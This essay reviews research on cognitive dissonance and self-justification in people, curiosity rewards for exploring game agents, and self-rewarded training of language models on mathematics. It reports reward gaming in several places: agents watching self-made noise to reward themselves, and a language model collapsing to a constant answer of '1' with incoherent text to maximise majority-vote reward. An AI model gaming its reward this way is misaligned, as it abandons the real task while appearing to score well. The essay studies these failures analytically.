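Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had male students at Stanford spend an hour on tedious tasks such as turning pegs on a board. They then paid some students $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Later the students rated the tasks from −5 to +5. The average was +1.35 in the one-dollar group, −0.05 in the twenty-dollar group and −0.45 in a control group that had not lied. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, whereas students who lied for $1 needed another justification and so came to believe what they had said. If so, these students resolved the conflict between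 their opinion and their lie by giving up the opinion they would otherwise have held. Each group had only 20 students.

Later researchers mostly replaced payment with choice. They asked people to write an essay against their own views, and told some of them they were free to refuse. People who could have refused have no one else to blame for the essay, so they should feel more dissonance and change their minds more. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. The study was modelled on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which had ten people per group and reported a difference of 2.40 standard deviations between groups. Differences of 0.3 to 0.4 are typical in social psychology.

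In most laboratories, the students wrote arguments for raising their own tuition fees. A control group wrote about other policies that a university committee should examine.

| | For higher fees, free to refuse | For higher fees, told to write | Other policies, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for higher fees afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
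| Change in support | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The effect of choice did not replicate. Students who could refuse felt freer, but their attitudes afterwards differed from those of the instructed students by −0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). The essay's content did have an effect. Among students who could refuse, those who had argued for higher fees supported them by 0.26 standard deviations more than those who had written about other policies, although the average writer remained firmly opposed to higher fees.

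Writing against their own view also made students feel more conflicted and uncomfortable, as Festinger would have expected. But there was no sign that this discomfort changed their attitudes. Among students who argued for higher fees and were free to refuse, those who felt worse supported the increase less. Discomfort could still have played a part, because the students who most disliked the increase also had the most reason to feel bad about defending it. Students may instead have persuaded themselves by thinking up good arguments, which would be ordinary reasoning and might even count as learning.

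The replication tested only the version with essays and choice. It did not repeat the 1959 experiment with payments or the other experiments in the dissonance tradition. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024), a reply to commentators, nonetheless concludes that small samples are a pervasive problem in dissonance research.

A founding case study is also in doubt. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, who had predicted a catastrophic flood in 1954 and promised that flying saucers would rescue her followers. By their account, the failed prediction strengthened the group's belief and led its members to seek converts. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, uses newly unsealed archives to argue that Martin instead recanted, the group dissolved and its attempts to win converts stopped.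 An article republished by the history site Bunk adds that, in Kelly's reading of Festinger's papers, the researchers and their hired observers intervened in the group, and Riecken quickly gained high status in it as "Brother Henry".

If Kelly is right, the cult in the best-known story of people clinging to a refuted belief in fact gave up its belief when the world plainly contradicted it. A forum reply, *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, points out that, on Kelly's account, Festinger's team went out to spread its theory after its own prediction had failed, so the researchers are a better example of the mechanism than the cult.

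### Explanations for choices nobody made

People in dissonance experiments know what they have done, but Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) misled people about their own choices. They showed each of 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the *rejected* face instead.

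Participants noticed immediately on about 13% of the switched trials. Counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something raises the figure to about a quarter. The rest mostly explained a choice they had not made. Some cited features, such as earrings, that only the face now in front of them had, so these can't have been the reason for choosing the other face. The researchers found no clear difference in certainty, detail or emotion between these explanations and those for genuine choices.

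Some people may have stayed silent out of politeness, and little depends on a preference between two strangers' faces. Still, the explanations matter for the claim that inner conflict leads to correction, because most participants gave no sign of conflict and could not resolve a contradiction they had not detected. The same group reported in 2014 that when participants saw the pair again, they tended to choose the face they had originally rejected. Ortega and colleagues' sequence model made a similar mistake when it treated its own choice of box as evidence of where the prize was, but the human participants drew conclusions from a choice they had not made.

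The split-brain patients Michael Gazzaniga studied were cut off from the relevant knowledge more completely. Surgeons had severed the main connection between the two halves of their brains to control epilepsy. Each half sees the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left half can speak. In the best-known test, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to the left half of one patient's brain and a snowy scene to the right half, then asked him to point to related pictures. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand and to a shovel, which goes with snow, with his left. When they asked why, he immediately said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

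The speaking hemisphere had seen the shovel being chosen but not the snow. In Chater and Loewenstein's terms, the story about the shed is an excellent explanation, because it is short and covers everything that hemisphere knew. The patient could have said he didn't know why his left hand had pointed to the shovel. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes up reasons for behaviour it did not initiate. His evidence comes from a handful of unusual patients, often described case by case, so it gives no rate to compare with the figures for choice blindness.

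### Motivated reasoning as misapplied reinforcement

None of these explanations requires a motive for self-deception. *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, proposes a mechanism for cases where people do have such a motive. When a plan turns out worse than expected, the brain reduces the influence of the processes that produced it. This is useful if the plan was to visit a country full of lions. In the visual system, the same learning would be fatal, because recognising a lion is unpleasant, and a visual system that learned from that would stop recognising lions. The essay therefore supposes that the brain largely shields perception from this kind of learning.

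Many ways of finding things out, however, are actions, and rewards and punishments shape actions. Examples include turning one's head to check whether a yellow blob is a lion and opening a budgeting program when the tax bill is probably overdue. Suppose that opening the program feels like −4 half the time and like 0 otherwise, so its learned value settles near −2. If leaving it closed leads to a fine worth −10 months later, and the learner counts distant losses at a tenth of their size, then leaving it closed has a value of −1, and the learner avoids opening it. This can happen without the person ever believing that the taxes are paid. According to the essay, a process that is only 5% open to reinforcement might be enough to teach someone not to check.

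The essay calls its idea speculative and reports no test. The evidence on avoidance fits this idea and Chater and Loewenstein's account equally well. In their account, a person stays away from news because they expect it to hurt, perhaps on the first occasion. If avoidance is learned through reinforcement, it should grow as the bad news is repeated and spread to whatever resembles its source. An experimenter could distinguish the two accounts by following people from their first unpleasant result to their tenth. The fee essays can't do this because each student wrote only one.

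Reinforcement explains little about choice blindness or the split-brain patient, because people in both cases gave fluent false explanations without facing any unpleasant conclusion. It also has to allow for the trivia experiments, where people wanted the answers even to questions they had probably got wrong, although learning the truth there did them almost no harm. The account is most plausible as a theory of why people stop looking for answers when looking has often hurt and not looking does no harm until later, but a different theory is needed to explain how they invent an answer.

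### Where the answers came from

In the trivia studies, the experimenters knew the answers and showed them on a screen. The choice-blindness participants had only the switched photograph and their memory of a brief look at the faces, and the split-brain patient's speaking hemisphere had no access to the snow scene. This comparison is limited because no single study varied the source of the answer while holding everything else constant. Trivia players also wanted the answer because they knew they were unsure, whereas most people in the face experiment felt no need to look again. A drive to resolve uncertainty would not have led them to ask to see both photographs side by side, which would have exposed the switch at once.

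The fee essays belong to neither group. No fact settles how much tuition a student should favour, so a change of attitude is not in itself an error. The experiment shows that arguing for a position shifts opinion towards it, but not whether the new opinion is less reasonable than the old one.

Much of this evidence depends on features of people that machines may lack. The memory advantage that Gruber and colleagues measured was associated with activity in particular brain circuits for reward and memory. A language model in ordinary use has no counterpart, because its parameters stay fixed while it answers questions. A shift in ratings is also not enough to show discomfort. Researchers have reported a dissonance-like shift in GPT-4o after it wrote essays, but even in the human replication, where students could be asked how they felt, discomfort did not account for the change.

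The assumption that perception is shielded from desire may be the least safe one to carry over from people to language models. Both Chater and Loewenstein's theory and the reinforcement essay assume that wanting something to be true has little direct effect on what a person sees, so motivated people have to influence their beliefs by choosing where to look. Chater and Loewenstein call this a simplification and cite research suggesting that desires do affect perception. Natural selection would have favored whatever protection people have, because animals that failed to see lions were more likely to die. A language model has no comparable protection when a trainer rewards it for being certain.

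## Experiments with exploring agents: surprise, noise and disagreement

An agent that explores a video game chooses where to go, but the game determines what appears on the screen when it gets there. Researchers can therefore reward the agent for finding uncertainty without letting it make up the answers. The three main rewards, all with roots in the early 1990s, are for prediction errors, disagreement among several predictive models, and progress in learning. Each is a substitute for expected information gain, which theoretical knowledge-seeking agents can calculate exactly but a neural network looking at images cannot.

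### Rewarding prediction error

Jürgen Schmidhuber's original design for a curious machine, published in 1991, used prediction errors directly as rewards, according to *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021). The agent trains a model to predict what it will see after each action, and the worse the prediction, the higher the reward. In a familiar room the model predicts well and the reward fades, so the agent gets more reward by going somewhere new.

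But not every error comes from inexperience. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, imagine an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No model will ever predict where each leaf goes, so the leaves keep producing a reward although their motion makes no difference to the agent. The paper's remedy is to predict a summary of each image instead of its pixels:

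1. An encoder turns each image x into a list of numbers, its features φ(x).
2. An inverse model receives the features of two successive images and guesses which action the agent took in between. Training adjusts the encoder to make this guess easier.
3. A forward model receives the features of the current image and the action, and predicts the features of the next image, x′.
4. The agent's reward is r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(x′) − φ(x′)‖², the squared distance between the predicted and the actual features, multiplied by a constant.

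Moving leaves don't help the inverse model guess whether the agent turned left or right, so training doesn't push the encoder to record them. The inverse model also keeps the encoder from describing every image with the same numbers. An encoder trained only to make its features predictable could do this, and the prediction error would be zero everywhere even though the system had learned nothing.

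Pathak and colleagues tested agents in a nine-room maze from the game Doom, where the environment rewarded them only for finding a vest. The best route from the farthest room took about 350 steps, and they report that curiosity was crucial to finding the vest. A curious agent also got through a significant portion of the first level of Super Mario Bros. without being given a score, and then explored later levels faster than an agent starting from scratch.

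Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, removed the score from 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because in some games an agent can score well just by staying alive. Measured by the hidden score, agents using inverse-model features beat random play in 75% of the Atari games, and agents whose encoder was a fixed random network did so in 70%. In Breakout, the player hits a ball at a wall of bricks, and each hit leaves a more complicated pattern that is harder to predict. Losing the last life restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times, so the agent tries to stay alive without any reward for doing so.

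Random play is a weak baseline, and the hidden score measures how well curiosity suits a game, not how much the agent knows. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works partly because designers lay out games to lead players from one novelty to the next. The curious agent sometimes did worse than random play where the score had little to do with novelty or where it explored badly. Curiosity can also lead an agent into danger. *Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) found that, in a small maze with lava, an agent without curiosity scored 78 out of 100 on average, and one with the 2017 reward scored 56. The researchers explain that places near the lava attract the curious agent because they are hard to predict, but also kill it. This comparison is weak, however, because the curious agent's results varied widely over five runs.

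### A television with a remote control

The standard example of the problem with noise is a television showing static, which Pathak and colleagues take from Schmidhuber. No model can predict the next frame, so an agent rewarded for its prediction errors may watch forever. Inverse-model features solve this if the agent can't affect the television. Burda and colleagues therefore put a television in a maze and let the agent press a button to bring up a random picture.

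If the agent has a remote control, a change of picture reveals that it pressed the button. Training therefore pushes the encoder to record the picture, and the forward model can't predict which one will come next. Burda and colleagues point out that an agent that is itself the source of randomness can reward itself without making progress. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found the same weakness in simple grid worlds. Agents rewarded for prediction error explored better than agents with no curiosity when there was no noise, but they stopped exploring effectively when one of the available actions produced noise.

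In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) measured how much noise hurts exploration in MountainCar, a simulation of a car in a valley. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the car reached. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. An agent guided by prediction error with inverse-model features reached 90.9% of the cells without this control and only 12.8% with it. The design makes distraction especially harmful, because the car can't move while the agent is producing noise.

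Mavor-Parker and colleagues proposed rewarding the agent with the squared prediction error minus the estimated noise. Their network predicts both the next image and how far that prediction is likely to be off by chance. In their grid worlds, the agent kept exploring when the television was present. But if the network attributes too much of its error to chance, the reward disappears where the agent still has something to learn. In the MountainCar test by Hou and colleagues, this method reached only 33% of the cells without noise and 13.2% with noise.

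### Disagreement among several models

In 1992, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed query by committee, a method for learning when labels are hard to obtain. The learner trains several models on the examples already labeled, then requests a label for the example on which the models disagree most, which it can identify without knowing the correct label.

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, turned this idea into a reward for exploring agents. They trained five forward models, each with different starting parameters and a different random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions,

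r = (1/5) Σ ‖fᵢ(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖²,

where fᵢ is the prediction of model i for image x and action a, and f̄ is the average of the five predictions.

To see why this helps with noise, suppose each observation is a single number. A television shows 0 or 10 at random, and two closed doors each hide an 8. Mavor-Parker and colleagues use a standard result that splits the expected squared error into three parts: noise, bias (the squared distance between the average prediction and the true average) and variance (the disagreement).

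| | Five predictions | Noise | Bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television, after a few looks | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 25 | 0 | 4 | 29 |
| Television, after thousands of looks | 4.9, 5, 5, 5, 5.1 | 25 | 0 | 0.004 | 25.004 |
| First door, unopened | 1, 3, 4, 6, 6 | 0 | 16 | 3.6 | 19.6 |
| Second door, unopened | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The best prediction for the television is its average, 5. After n looks, the variance between the models is roughly 25/n, so it shrinks towards zero as they settle on the average. But each picture is still 5 away from that prediction, so the squared error stays at 25. After thousands of looks, an agent rewarded for prediction error would still choose the television over the first door, while one rewarded for disagreement would choose the door.

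The example also shows two weaknesses of disagreement. After only a few looks, the models still disagree slightly more about the television (4) than about the first door (3.6), so the agent may waste time on noise before they converge. Disagreement also doesn't lead the agent to the second door, because all five models are wrong about it in the same way. Different starting parameters and different data make shared errors less likely but can't rule them out. An agent whose models agree on something false has little reason to check it, just like an ideal agent that starts out confidently wrong.

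The agents have to be rewarded for the variance of the predictions, not of the errors. If the truth is 5, two models that predict 2 and 8 are both off by 3, so their errors have zero variance even though the predictions differ. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta also tried rewarding the variance of the errors, and the agents did significantly worse.

They also tested disagreement on pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 always led to another 0, whereas a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. With enough data, the disagreement reward fell almost to zero for both, but the prediction-error reward stayed higher for the 1s. In the maze experiment, agents also received a reward for reaching a goal. The two methods did about equally well without the television, and disagreement did better with it. Disagreement also did better in Atari games that randomly repeated the agent's previous action, though it started more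 slowly in Pong.

The formula for the disagreement reward does not contain the next image, so the agent can calculate how a small change in an action would affect the reward without trying the action. This let Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta train a real robot arm with fewer than 1,000 attempts. After the arm had interacted 700 times with a training set of objects, they put three unfamiliar objects in front of it and counted how often it touched one in 80 attempts. The disagreement agent touched an object about 67% of the time, a random agent 17%, and an agent rewarded for prediction error 1%.

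The gap between 67% and 1% overstates the value of disagreement as a reward, because the two agents also differed in how they were trained. The disagreement agent used the more efficient training method that its formula allows, while the prediction-error agent used ordinary reinforcement learning, which needs far more data. Also, a robot that touches objects has not necessarily learned how they behave.

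### Later tests of disagreement

*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) compared eight methods using the same underlying learning algorithm. Agents controlled a simulated two-legged walker, a four-legged robot or a robot arm. They first explored for up to two million steps with only an intrinsic reward, then had 100,000 steps to learn a task such as running or reaching for a corner. When agents learned from images, the 2017 prediction-error reward did best, ahead of disagreement. When they received exact positions and speeds, the best results came from two methods that spread the agent's observations as widely as possible.

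These tasks contain no television or similar trap, so they do not test disagreement where it should help most. The lack of such traps may also explain why the methods that maximised entropy did well, although in theory entropy-seeking agents get stuck on noise. None of the eight methods solved the benchmark. The best reached 40 to 70% of the performance of an agent trained on the task for two million steps, and agents that received exact positions often did about as well with no exploration phase. In 9 of 18 comparisons, which grouped the methods by type, exploring for longer brought no improvement or made later results worse. Laskin and colleagues call this potentially the biggest drawback of current methods.

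Le and colleagues tested disagreement with an agent that carried the television through a 3D maze and could watch fresh static at any time instead of looking for a red box. An agent without curiosity earned an average of about 0.85 out of 1, and disagreement did not beat it. Only Le and colleagues' own method did, with about 0.9. It stores past prediction errors in a memory and rewards the agent only for errors that the memory can't reconstruct. The memory learns to partly reconstruct the errors that static produces, so the agent gets less reward for them.

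In the noisy version of MountainCar, the agent using disagreement visited 61.0% of the cells, down from 91.2% without noise, but it retained much more of its performance than the agent using prediction error. The argument that variance falls to zero assumes that the models have enough data to converge. If a television shows static in thousands of pixels, the models may take a long time to converge, and the agent is not exploring in the meantime.

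Outcomes that are hard to predict can have the same effect as noise. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta describe a robot arm that pushes a bunch of keys. The keys obey ordinary mechanics and don't move randomly, but predicting where each one will land is so hard that a curious robot could play with them indefinitely. What counts as noise for an agent therefore depends partly on what its model can learn.

### Rewarding progress

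Also in 1991, Schmidhuber proposed solving the noise problem by rewarding the *reduction* in prediction error. Static never becomes more predictable, so it produces no reward. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues considered this idea and wrote that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. Hou and colleagues propose one, partly inspired by research suggesting that people monitor their own progress as they explore.

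Their method, learning progress monitoring, uses two networks. A dynamics model predicts the next observation, and an error model learns how wrong the previous version of the dynamics model tended to be in each situation. The reward is

r = g(o, a) − log(MSE),

where g is the old model's expected log error for observation o and action a, and MSE is the current model's mean squared error. If opening the first door and training on the result reduces the squared error from 19.6 to 4.9, the reward is log 4, or 1.39. At the television, the squared error remains 25 and the reward is zero.

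Hou and colleagues prove, for a simplified model with Gaussian noise, that the reward is always at least a fixed positive multiple of the information gain, so it is zero only when the information gain is zero. They describe the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain, but this bound alone does not prove that. Under the bound, a place that offers little information could still have a large reward, so an agent comparing two places could choose the less informative one.

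On the handwritten digits, the rewards for both kinds of pair fell to zero after about 150 training steps, while the method that subtracts estimated noise took about 400. In a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, agents using learning progress reached an average of 1,348 across three versions of the maze, 7.6% more than with the next best method. One version had a wall of random pixels, and another showed the agent a random photograph whenever it stood idle. A rival method did slightly better in the third version, which had no noise. Learning progress gave the best results in four of six comparisons on Atari games, where agents also received the game's score.

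Learning progress did less well in MountainCar. With noise, it led the agent to 67.0% of the cells, compared with 61.0% for disagreement, but there were only five runs of each and the results for learning progress varied widely, so the difference could easily be chance. Without noise, learning progress reached only 76.5%, compared with 91.2% for disagreement. A method that resists noise may therefore explore less well when there is none. One reason could be that the reward is zero both when there is nothing left to learn and when the agent faces a puzzle that would take a thousand attempts before its predictions began to improve.

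### An active-inference agent in games

AXIOM, an agent that Conor Heins and colleagues presented in 2025, applies active inference to simple video games. It models each scene as a collection of moving objects and adds new components to its model when the existing ones don't explain what it observes. It chooses actions by expected free energy, with points as its preferred outcome. Heins and colleagues report that it masters various games within 10,000 steps, very little experience by the standards of deep reinforcement learning.

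Unlike Burda's agents, AXIOM receives the score during training, so its success doesn't show what a drive for information can achieve alone. It also starts with useful assumptions about objects and how they move, which may account for much of its speed. AXIOM is evidence that active inference can work outside toy mazes, but only weak evidence that resolving uncertainty is why it works.

### Why false certainty does not pay

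Each of these agents has a policy, which chooses actions, and one or more models, which predict what will happen. The policy earns a reward for finding places where predictions are wrong, inconsistent or improving, and the models are trained to match what the agent then observes. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta make the opposition between policy and models explicit in the method they used on the robot, which alternates between adjusting the actions to increase the models' disagreement and adjusting the models to reduce their errors.

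With this division, neither the policy nor the models benefit from false certainty. If the models became certain without good reason, the policy would lose its reward for their disagreement. The models can't reduce their errors just by being more confident, because the game determines the next image, even when the agent chooses where to look.

When exploration fails, the agent usually wastes time but doesn't learn something false. In the example, after thousands of looks at the television, the models correctly predict an average of 5, and nothing has trained the agent to believe that the next picture will be a 10. The second door is more worrying because the models share an error and the agent has no incentive to look. Opening the door for any other reason would still correct the models.

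The opposite reward, for seeing what is familiar, can also be useful if the agent can't block out its surroundings. Le and colleagues mention research on agents rewarded this way and consider the approach suitable for unstable environments, where disruption comes regardless of what the agent does. The surroundings there become predictable only once the agent learns to protect itself.

### What games cannot show about text

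A maze agent that looks again gets another observation from the maze, whereas a language model that trains on its own answers generates its own observations. The model's average surprise at those answers is their entropy, which doesn't depend on whether they are right. More samples give a better estimate of the model's own probabilities but no new information about the question.

Disagreement also means something different when the answers come from a single model. The five forward models had different starting parameters and different samples of experience, and they converged because they were learning about the same world. Ten answers from one language model come from the same parameters and training data, so they may agree because they share an error, as with the second door. Rewarding a language model for finding questions it is unsure of would at least encourage the right behavior, but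 someone or something would still have to answer them.

Games also avoid the problem of the misprinted reference book. An exploring agent predicts what will appear on the screen, and whatever appears is by definition correct. A language model that learns to predict a mistaken web page perfectly, by contrast, has learned something false about the page's subject, and these experiments don't test for that.

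The usual measures have a similar limitation. The researchers counted points, places visited or objects touched, because these are easy to record in a simulator. They seldom checked whether an agent's predictions were well calibrated, or whether it could discover and correct a false belief that all its models shared. Good coverage of a maze shows that a reward led the agent to new experience, which is only the first step in correcting an error.

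## Training language models to agree with themselves

Researchers have tested majority-vote and confidence rewards mostly on competition mathematics, where each problem has a short final answer that a program can compare with other answers. Researchers also know the correct answers, so they can withhold them during training and use them afterwards to check what the model actually learned.

### Two rewards without an answer key

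Majority-vote training repeats a short loop:

1. Draw a batch of questions and have the model write several solutions to each.
2. Extract the final answer from each solution and group the solutions by answer.
3. Treat the answer of the largest group as correct.
4. Give every solution in that group a reward of 1 and every other solution 0.
5. Update the model once, then return to step 1 with the updated model.

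Because of the last step, the labels change as the model changes. The method also requires answers that software can match, which makes it awkward for code, since two programs can differ in every line and still do the same thing.

Confidence rewards don't need a vote. Suppose a solution has n tokens y₁ to yₙ. Let πₜ be the model's probability distribution over the token at position t, and U the distribution that makes every token in the vocabulary equally likely. With H for entropy and D for divergence, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, by Bingxiang He and colleagues, lists these rewards among others:

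- token-level entropy, r = −(1/n) Σ H(πₜ);
- sequence probability, r = Π πₜ(yₜ);
- average log-probability, r = (1/n) Σ log πₜ(yₜ), which the paper calls trajectory-level entropy;
- self-certainty, r = (1/n) Σ D(U ‖ πₜ).

All four reward the model for concentrating its probability, but it can raise each one in a different way. Sequence probability favours short answers. A careful solution of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a sequence probability of 0.0066. A five-token guess, with each token at 0.8, has a sequence probability of 0.33, about fifty times as high.

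Averaging over tokens removes this bias but rewards padding. Suppose a solution of 100 tokens has an average entropy of 0.19 bits. If the model adds 900 repetitive tokens with an entropy of 0.01 bits each, the average falls to 0.028 bits, and the reward improves even though the mathematics is the same.

Self-certainty depends heavily on how little probability the model gives to unlikely tokens. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a self-certainty of 2.99 bits. Probabilities of 0.499, 0.499, 0.001 and 0.001 give 3.48 bits, so the reward is higher even though the top two tokens are equally likely.

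### Early gains

Zuo and colleagues tested majority-vote training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's seven-billion-parameter model for mathematics. They sampled 64 solutions to each question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school students, the average accuracy of a single answer rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it rose from 46.7% to 83.4%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

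The model trained on the same questions it was tested on, though without their answers. That makes sense if the goal is to answer those particular questions, but it is weak evidence of a general improvement. The AIME set also has only 30 questions, so the gain is about eight more correct answers. However, Zuo and colleagues also trained models on one benchmark and tested them on the others, and they report substantial improvements there too.

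Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, keeping training and test questions separate. They trained the same Qwen model on 12,000 problems from MATH, on 919 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, or on DAPO, a set of about 17,400 harder problems. They measured its average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams and on the AMC, a related competition. Peak accuracy was roughly double the untrained model's with all three training sets. Training on majority votes did about as well as training on gold labels for MATH and the old AIME problems. For DAPO, accuracy with majority votes at first rose about as fast as with gold labels and reached about 75% of the gold-label run's final level.

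These gains are larger than sharpening alone would produce, because a model that always gave its original majority answer could only be as accurate as that majority. He and colleagues report that before majority-vote training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8% when the most common of its 1,024 answers to each question was used. After training, its single answers averaged 68.1%. They say these scores are from the 2024 AIME, but Zuo and colleagues report 68.1% for the AMC. On either test, learning from one question must have changed the model's answers to others.

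### What the model learned

Some of the improvement probably came from learning to finish solutions within the token limit. Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on each of five difficulty levels of MATH-500. Before training, it solved 25.9% of the easiest problems and 32.5% of those at the second-hardest level, so difficulty can't have been its main obstacle. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, in a test that cut solutions off at 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy was 71.2%. At the hardest level, accuracy rose much less, from 22.3% to 39.2%. Shafayat and colleagues print examples of solutions from the untrained 7B model that hit the limit before reaching an answer.

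Models already trained to follow instructions gain less from majority-vote training. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), it raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76.4% to 78.2% on MATH-500, the same score as training with gold labels. Zuo and colleagues raised the base version of that model, which lacks instruction training, from 60.5% to 80.5%. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different training questions and test settings, but it suggests that ordinary instruction training also provides much of the 20-point gain.

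In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues tested this suspicion by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that did not indicate the right answer. Its MATH-500 score rose by about 21 points with random rewards and about 24 with rewards for a wrong answer, compared with about 27 when they rewarded the majority answer and about 29 when they rewarded the correct one. The same spurious rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models. Qwen's mathematical models tend to reason in computer code without running it, and they did so more often as training went on, even when the reward was spurious.

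A higher score for a Qwen model therefore doesn't prove that its votes carried information about which answers were right. Results from other model families are better evidence. In experiments by Zuo and colleagues, a Llama model with eight billion parameters improved from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500 and from 4.6% to 10.0% on the AIME. Mistral-Nemo improved from 40.8% to 51.0% on MATH-500 but fell from 0.8% to zero on the AIME. The experiments did not also train these models with a random reward, which would show how much of the improvement depended on the vote.

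He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 32 DAPO problems, using its own majority answers as labels. They chose problems on which those answers were almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was correct and the model was approaching full agreement with itself. Its scores on the AIME and AMC still improved, which correct labels can't explain because there were almost none. Those scores also didn't reveal that the model had learned to give false answers consistently on the training problems.

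### Lucky hits

Zuo and colleagues offer a different explanation for how a model can learn from majority votes that are usually wrong. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on the AIME, the majority answer was correct on only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards matched those that correct labels would have given. The model's wrong answers were widely scattered, and the most common answer made up only 16.6% of all predictions. So even when the majority answer was wrong, most wrong answers differed from it and correctly received a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call these cases lucky hits.

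The 92% makes the reward look more informative than it is. Suppose 32 solutions include five with the wrong answer A, three with the correct answer B, and 24 with other wrong answers, no two alike. The vote rewards A, yet 24 of the 32 rewards (75%) are correct, because the scattered wrong answers get zero. Under GRPO, the A solutions have an advantage of +2.32 and all the others −0.43, so A becomes more probable and every other answer, including B, becomes less probable. The training correctly discourages the scattered wrong answers, but it replaces them with another wrong answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how a popular wrong answer gains a larger share of the vote in each round.

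Lucky hits also become rarer as training makes the solutions agree more often, because they depend on disagreement. If all 32 solutions eventually give the wrong answer A, each receives a reward of 1, and the share of correct rewards falls from 75% to zero.

### Collapse on the DAPO problems

When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on DAPO with rewards it gave itself, accuracy on the held-out tests peaked at about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, whereas with gold labels it kept improving slowly. As the self-rewarded model's accuracy fell, its reward jumped and its outputs suddenly diverged from those of the original model. After 1,200 steps, it answered every question with a few incoherent words and a final answer of 1; one full solution was the word "espionage", a dash and the number 1.

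The model had found an optimal policy. Its average reward on a question is the share of its solutions that give the most common answer, which can't exceed 1. A model that gets every question right in 70% of its solutions has an average reward of 0.7. If it gives the answer 1 to every question, all its solutions agree and its average reward rises to 1. A model that was always right would also earn the maximum, but it would have to solve the problems, whereas a model that always gives the same answer doesn't even have to read them.

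Under gold labels, the constant answer would earn a reward only on questions whose answer is 1. Shafayat and colleagues penalized divergence from the original model, but with a weight of only 0.001. An increase in reward from 0.7 to 1 would outweigh any divergence below 300 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so the penalty did little to discourage the constant answer.

The collapsed model was certain only of its answer. The words before the answer were nearly random, so their entropy was very high. Rewarding low token-level entropy would have discouraged this behaviour, although it encourages others.

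Qwen3-14B-Base, a newer and larger model, also collapsed on DAPO. The original 7B model deteriorated on MATH too when Shafayat and colleagues trained it for more than two passes through the problems. They suspect that harder problems make collapse happen sooner because becoming consistent is easier for the model than learning to solve them.

### Five rewards and three kinds of failure

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with majority votes and with each of the four confidence rewards, tuning the settings separately for each. Accuracy generally rose at first and later fell, but the models deteriorated in different ways:

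- With majority votes or self-certainty, accuracy declined slowly, and neither run collapsed during one pass through the data.
- With sequence probability, the solutions became extremely short.
- With token-level entropy or average log-probability, the model filled its solutions with repetition.

Given the formulas, one would expect both short answers and repetition. Dividing by length would probably fix the short answers, as He and colleagues note, but the average-based rewards already divide by length and encourage repetition instead.

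The settings affected when the model collapsed more than whether it did. When He and colleagues combined the most stable settings they had found and kept training, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through DAPO. A penalty for diverging from the original model delayed the collapse of the majority-vote run by only about 40 steps. Reusing solutions generated before an update made collapse come much sooner. With the smallest batches, when most updates relied on votes from an outdated version of the model, it collapsed within 20 steps.

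The model collapsed sooner when more solutions voted on each question. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 solutions per question and within 220 with 16, but lasted a full pass with eight or fewer. The extra votes gave the model a clearer signal to follow its existing preference. They should have helped if the problem was having too few votes to find the true majority.

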